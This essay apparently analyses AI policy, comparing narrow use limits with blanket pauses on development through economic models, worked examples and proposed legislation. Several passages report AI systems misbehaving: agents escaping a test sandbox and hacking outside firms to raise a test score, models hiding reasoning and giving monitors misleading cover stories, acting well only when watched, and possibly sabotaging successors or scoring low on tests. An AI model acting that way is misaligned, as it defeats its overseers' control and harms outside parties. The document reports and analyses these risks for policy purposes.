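The answers depend greatly on the estimated danger, and nobody has a good estimate. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. With a starting belief of 2% instead, their formula would have every sector in the slower-growth example switch by year 15, while at 50% no sector would switch until about year 32. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of experts' and forecasters' estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. Given so much disagreement, the model is more useful for deciding which sectors should go first than for choosing dates.

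Gan points to another unknown, which is how productive safety research is. He separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to make models safer, and nobody has measured how much safer a month of research makes them.

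In Gan's example, a government promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. If research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy. The example's inputs come largely from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the figures are illustrative, but the two promises can still conflict.

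Harms also cross between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's model can cover a simple case, such as a software company's AI tool attacking a hospital, by counting the harm to the hospital as damage from the software sector. It is less suited to harms that involve several sectors at once, because it adds up each sector's damage separately and assumes that whether one sector can switch back to its old technology is unrelated to whether another can. If banks, hospitals and power companies all use the same AI model, one flaw could hit them together, and they might all find it hard to switch back for the same reason. A sector-by-sector plan would then underestimate the danger of later sectors adopting AI.

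All of these models treat a technology's capability or scale as a single number, which leaves out distinctions like Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos. A cap on the model's overall scale would have restricted coding help and hacking equally. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be optimal if regulation can prevent misuse, so their case for delay is weakest where capability gating prevents it.

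The models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops this assumption for two rival countries. If only the leading country limits its monthly risk while the other keeps racing, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the world's overall chance of one rises. This is because the limit slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when the rival can catch up and both are running very capable systems.

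An agreed pause avoids that problem, but each country must pay to check that the other isn't advancing in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up with the frozen leader and the less time the other side would have to respond. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the first day.

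## When does a narrow limit beat a blanket pause?

A blanket pause is expensive to monitor, and while it lasts everyone goes without any benefits the technology would have brought. A narrow limit, or scoped restriction, bars the technology in one context and leaves the others open, so it gives up much less of that benefit. But it leaves some of the harm in place, and some of the harm it blocks may reappear elsewhere.

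### A worked comparison

Suppose an AI service would do 100 units of good and 200 units of harm a year. Its use in hospitals accounts for 60% of the harm but only 10% of the good. The government could leave the service alone, pause it everywhere or bar it only from hospitals. The table gives the net result of each choice, then repeats the calculation for a safer service that would do 80 units of harm a year.

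| Policy | Harms of 200 | Harms of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −100 | +20 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital limit, fully kept | +10 | +58 |
| Hospital limit, half the barred harm displaced | −50 | +34 |

For the riskier service, the limit removes 120 units of harm and 10 of benefit, leaving 80 of harm and 90 of benefit. That is a net benefit of 10, compared with zero under a pause. If doctors then use the service on their own phones and half the removed harm returns, the net result falls to −50. The limit is better than the pause only if less than about 8% of the removed harm (10 out of 120) returns.

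The safer service leaves much more room for error. The hospital limit would be better than a pause even if all the harm it was meant to prevent still happened, although in that case having no limit would be better still.

These sums assume that a pause works perfectly. If people turned to a foreign copy and half of the riskier service's harm continued, the pause would net −100, counting only harm, as the table does. The hospital limit would do better at the same rate of displacement, netting −50. A pause may well have a lower rate of displacement than a limit, since doctors can't use a service that nobody runs. But anyone comparing the two needs an estimate of displacement for both.

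### Five tests

A narrow limit works best when most of the harm occurs in a context that a rule can specify. If hospitals accounted for only 10% of the riskier service's harm, the same as their share of the benefit, barring the service from hospitals would improve the result only from −100 to −90, because it would reduce harm and benefit in equal proportion, as a small pause would.

Somebody must also be able to check whether a use falls within the limit. Regulators often widen a limit until they can check it, and the wider limit blocks more beneficial uses. Suppose nobody can tell which requests come from hospitals, so the government bars all medical use. If that still removes 60% of the harm but now removes 30% of the benefit, the limit on the riskier service has a net value of −10, which is worse than the pause.

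For a narrow limit to work better than a blanket pause, little of the harm should move elsewhere, even if the activity does. A drone pilot who leaves the airport for an empty field poses much less danger there, but a hacker who switches to another model can still do the same harm.

People should be able to stop or undo the failures that still occur. Suppose the service is equally likely to be the riskier or the safer one, nobody knows which, and half the barred harm will come back. The hospital limit then averages −8, slightly worse than a pause. But if a trial lasting a tenth of the year would show which it is, the government could then pause the service if it is the riskier one and keep the limit if it is the safer one. The trial would lose 0.8 on average, and the even chance of a good result for the rest of the year would add 15.3, so the trial would beat an immediate pause by 14.5. If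 the government couldn't stop the service once it had started, the average would be −8 again.

Finally, the permitted use should provide evidence about the forbidden use. Otherwise the government will have no better grounds for lifting the limit after five years than on the first day. This matters less for a limit that nobody expects to lift, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps.

### Dangers that arise before release

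In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading labs did not pause. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

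Both proposals applied to the development of AI, because their supporters feared what the next systems might do. They would not have switched off the AI that people were already using.

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies shared this fear. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not say that development should be slowed yet.

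The best argument for pausing is that some dangers arise before a company has any customers to restrict. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. A limit on who could buy the model, or on what buyers could do with it, would not have prevented the breach.

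Customer limits don't stop theft either. A thief who copies a model's weights before release can run the model without the classifiers that run on the developer's server.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether.

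One idea under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The company agrees with its worried staff on this point, but the sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold each view.

Anthropic's reply is right. A rule allowing only internal use would withhold most of a model's benefits from the public while the developer's staff kept using it. If the main danger is that the model escapes or sabotages its developer's work, the rule fails as a narrow limit, because it gives up most of the benefits without preventing much of the harm.

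Pause advocates can also object that a limited rollout may teach very little about such a model. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well because it is being watched, months of good behavior are weak evidence of what it would do unwatched.

### The case against pausing

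Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

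In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs a company that profits from AI, and the forecast may be too hopeful, but if even a small part of it comes true, a year's delay would seriously harm people who are ill now.

Pause advocates can rightly answer part of this by pointing out that a pause on development doesn't require companies to withdraw the models they already sell. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests enforcing a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. A laboratory looking for new drugs could then keep using today's models, perhaps with more capacity than before. It would lose only the improvements that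 new models would have brought, so the worked example, in which a pause ends every benefit, overstates the loss from a pause like this one.

Another objection is that development would move to less careful companies or countries. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. According to Axios, American labs and policymakers also fear that if the US slowed down alone, it would lose the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up.

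Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and can steal American algorithms. Weaker American models would give them less to copy. Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries and would have time to catch up.

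In December, Lifland (2026) responded to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

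Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says little about international agreements. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If Amodei is right, a modest slowdown at home might be enough, and a pause would give up more than necessary. If Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown would not provide enough time, and narrow limits on customers would do even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, but Lifland's estimate of many years is also a judgment that nobody can yet test.

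Verifying a halt is easier within one country than between two. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require American companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation". This is plausible for a handful of known companies with huge data centers. It would be much harder to confirm that a rival government wasn't training a model in secret.

A halt can also be hard to end well. A fixed end date may come too early, and an open-ended halt may outlast the danger. If companies keep buying chips during the halt, capabilities may jump when training resumes. Lifland and colleagues treat a full pause as a stopgap until the government has rules for restarting training safely. This approach would reduce the problem if the government writes those rules.

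The money at stake makes any halt politically difficult, though not necessarily a mistake. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI.

### Between a limit and a pause

A government could also require a specific finding before halting a model. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

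With a stated trigger, companies know what to expect and officials have a harder time stopping a model for political reasons. On the public evidence, the June directive against Fable 5 would probably have failed such a test.

But a high threshold can protect a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. That risk depends largely on how much proof the government needs. Before a release, officials can show that a model can write attacks on power grids, but they can hardly prove that somebody will use it to do a billion dollars of damage. A trigger based on what the model can do in tests would be easier to apply before the release.

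Lifland and colleagues propose three further designs that would let some development continue:

- Companies would spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, including secret work on stronger models.
- Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. A new model could then not immediately help to build, or sabotage, its successor.
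- Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month.

The nine-month rule is a scoped restriction because it bars one use of a new model for a limited time. Unlike a limit on customers, it applies inside the company, where the danger is. But an auditor would have to distinguish AI research from other programming, which may be difficult when the same engineers do both.

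The risk ceiling comes closest to what a regulator wants, but the example figure of 1% a month is alarming. A company that ran that risk all year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three such companies would together have about a 30% chance, if their risks were independent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates are subjective, which makes this design easier for a government to abuse or bungle.

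OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry in November 2026. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Developers can measure it during training, before a model has done anything dangerous. But they also improve models afterwards through reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, so a limit on perplexity alone might miss some gains in ability.

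### The SAFE AI Act

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their outline, released on November 19, 2026, included emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

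A fuller discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for examination at both stages.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. The center could require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

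Officials can check a limit on an input such as computing power with meters and records, but a company that finds a better algorithm can make a stronger model with the same computing power. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, though it depends on good tests, and a company might train its models to score badly on them.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to order emergency halts. Until the other measures took effect, the government could stop a model but would have few tools for a more limited response.

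On December 4 the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and neither of two rival bills had become law. Both would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The White House had so far preferred cooperation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its September accord with technology companies as an agreement that they would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Officials have since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

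In his November essay, Amodei also asks Congress to limit the speed of AI development, to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He and the act's sponsors therefore agree that the government should be able to slow development, which limits on customers cannot do.

### Four cases

The table applies the five tests to four hazards. The answers are judgments, and new evidence could change several of them.

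| Test | Robotaxi and closed freeway lanes | Drone near an airport | Model skilled at cyberattack | Model that may act against its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule can name the harmful context | Yes, freeways | Yes, the airspace around runways | Partly, hacking functions | No |
| Somebody can check the boundary | Yes, with a map | Partly, through Remote ID | Partly, since attack and defense can look alike | Doubtful, because the model may get around the check |
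| Little harm moves elsewhere | Mostly | Yes, for pilots who obey | No, attackers can use open models | Unknown |
| People can stop or undo failures | They can fix software but not injuries | Not after a collision | Partly, while the developer keeps the weights | Perhaps not |
| Permitted use teaches about forbidden use | Partly | A little | Yes, through vetted defenders | Little, if the model knows it is being watched |

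Limiting the robotaxi's freeway driving is clearly better than a blanket pause, even if some passengers switch to human drivers. The company can learn only part of what it needs to know on city streets, which have cones and closed lanes but not freeway speeds. Freeway tests with a specialist on board largely fill that gap.

The drone case is even easier, although a collision with an airliner could kill hundreds of people. Grounding every drone in the country would stop roof inspections a hundred miles from the nearest runway, and a pilot who already ignores the limit near airports might well ignore the ban too. Hardly any drone pilot has a good reason to fly across an active runway, so pilots don't need to learn how to do it safely.

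A model skilled at cyberattack is a closer case. Some attackers will get past the classifiers, and others will turn to open models. But a pause on the stronger model would leave those open models available and deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Vetted access is therefore better than a pause as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and the vetting works. If testers found an easy way around the classifiers, the developer should withdraw the public version and keep the vetted one. It is safer to hold off on publishing the weights, since that can't be undone.

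Limits on customers are nearly useless when a model may act against its developers, but limits inside the company can help. The nine-month rule, for example, would keep a suspect model away from the training of its successor, where sabotage could do the most damage. But such limits depend on controls that the model may be able to get around. If a developer has real evidence that a particular model is working against it, halting that model's training and use is the better choice, even if a rival carries on. The developer could keep older models in service.

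The evidence so far falls short of that. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies to get a better test score, which was reckless and illegal, but it doesn't show that they had turned on OpenAI. The break-ins also show how difficult even a narrow exception to a halt would be. Researchers would need to run the suspect model to find out what was wrong with it, much as Waymo needs test drives on freeways. Waymo's specialist can brake, but researchers may not be able to contain the model, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment.
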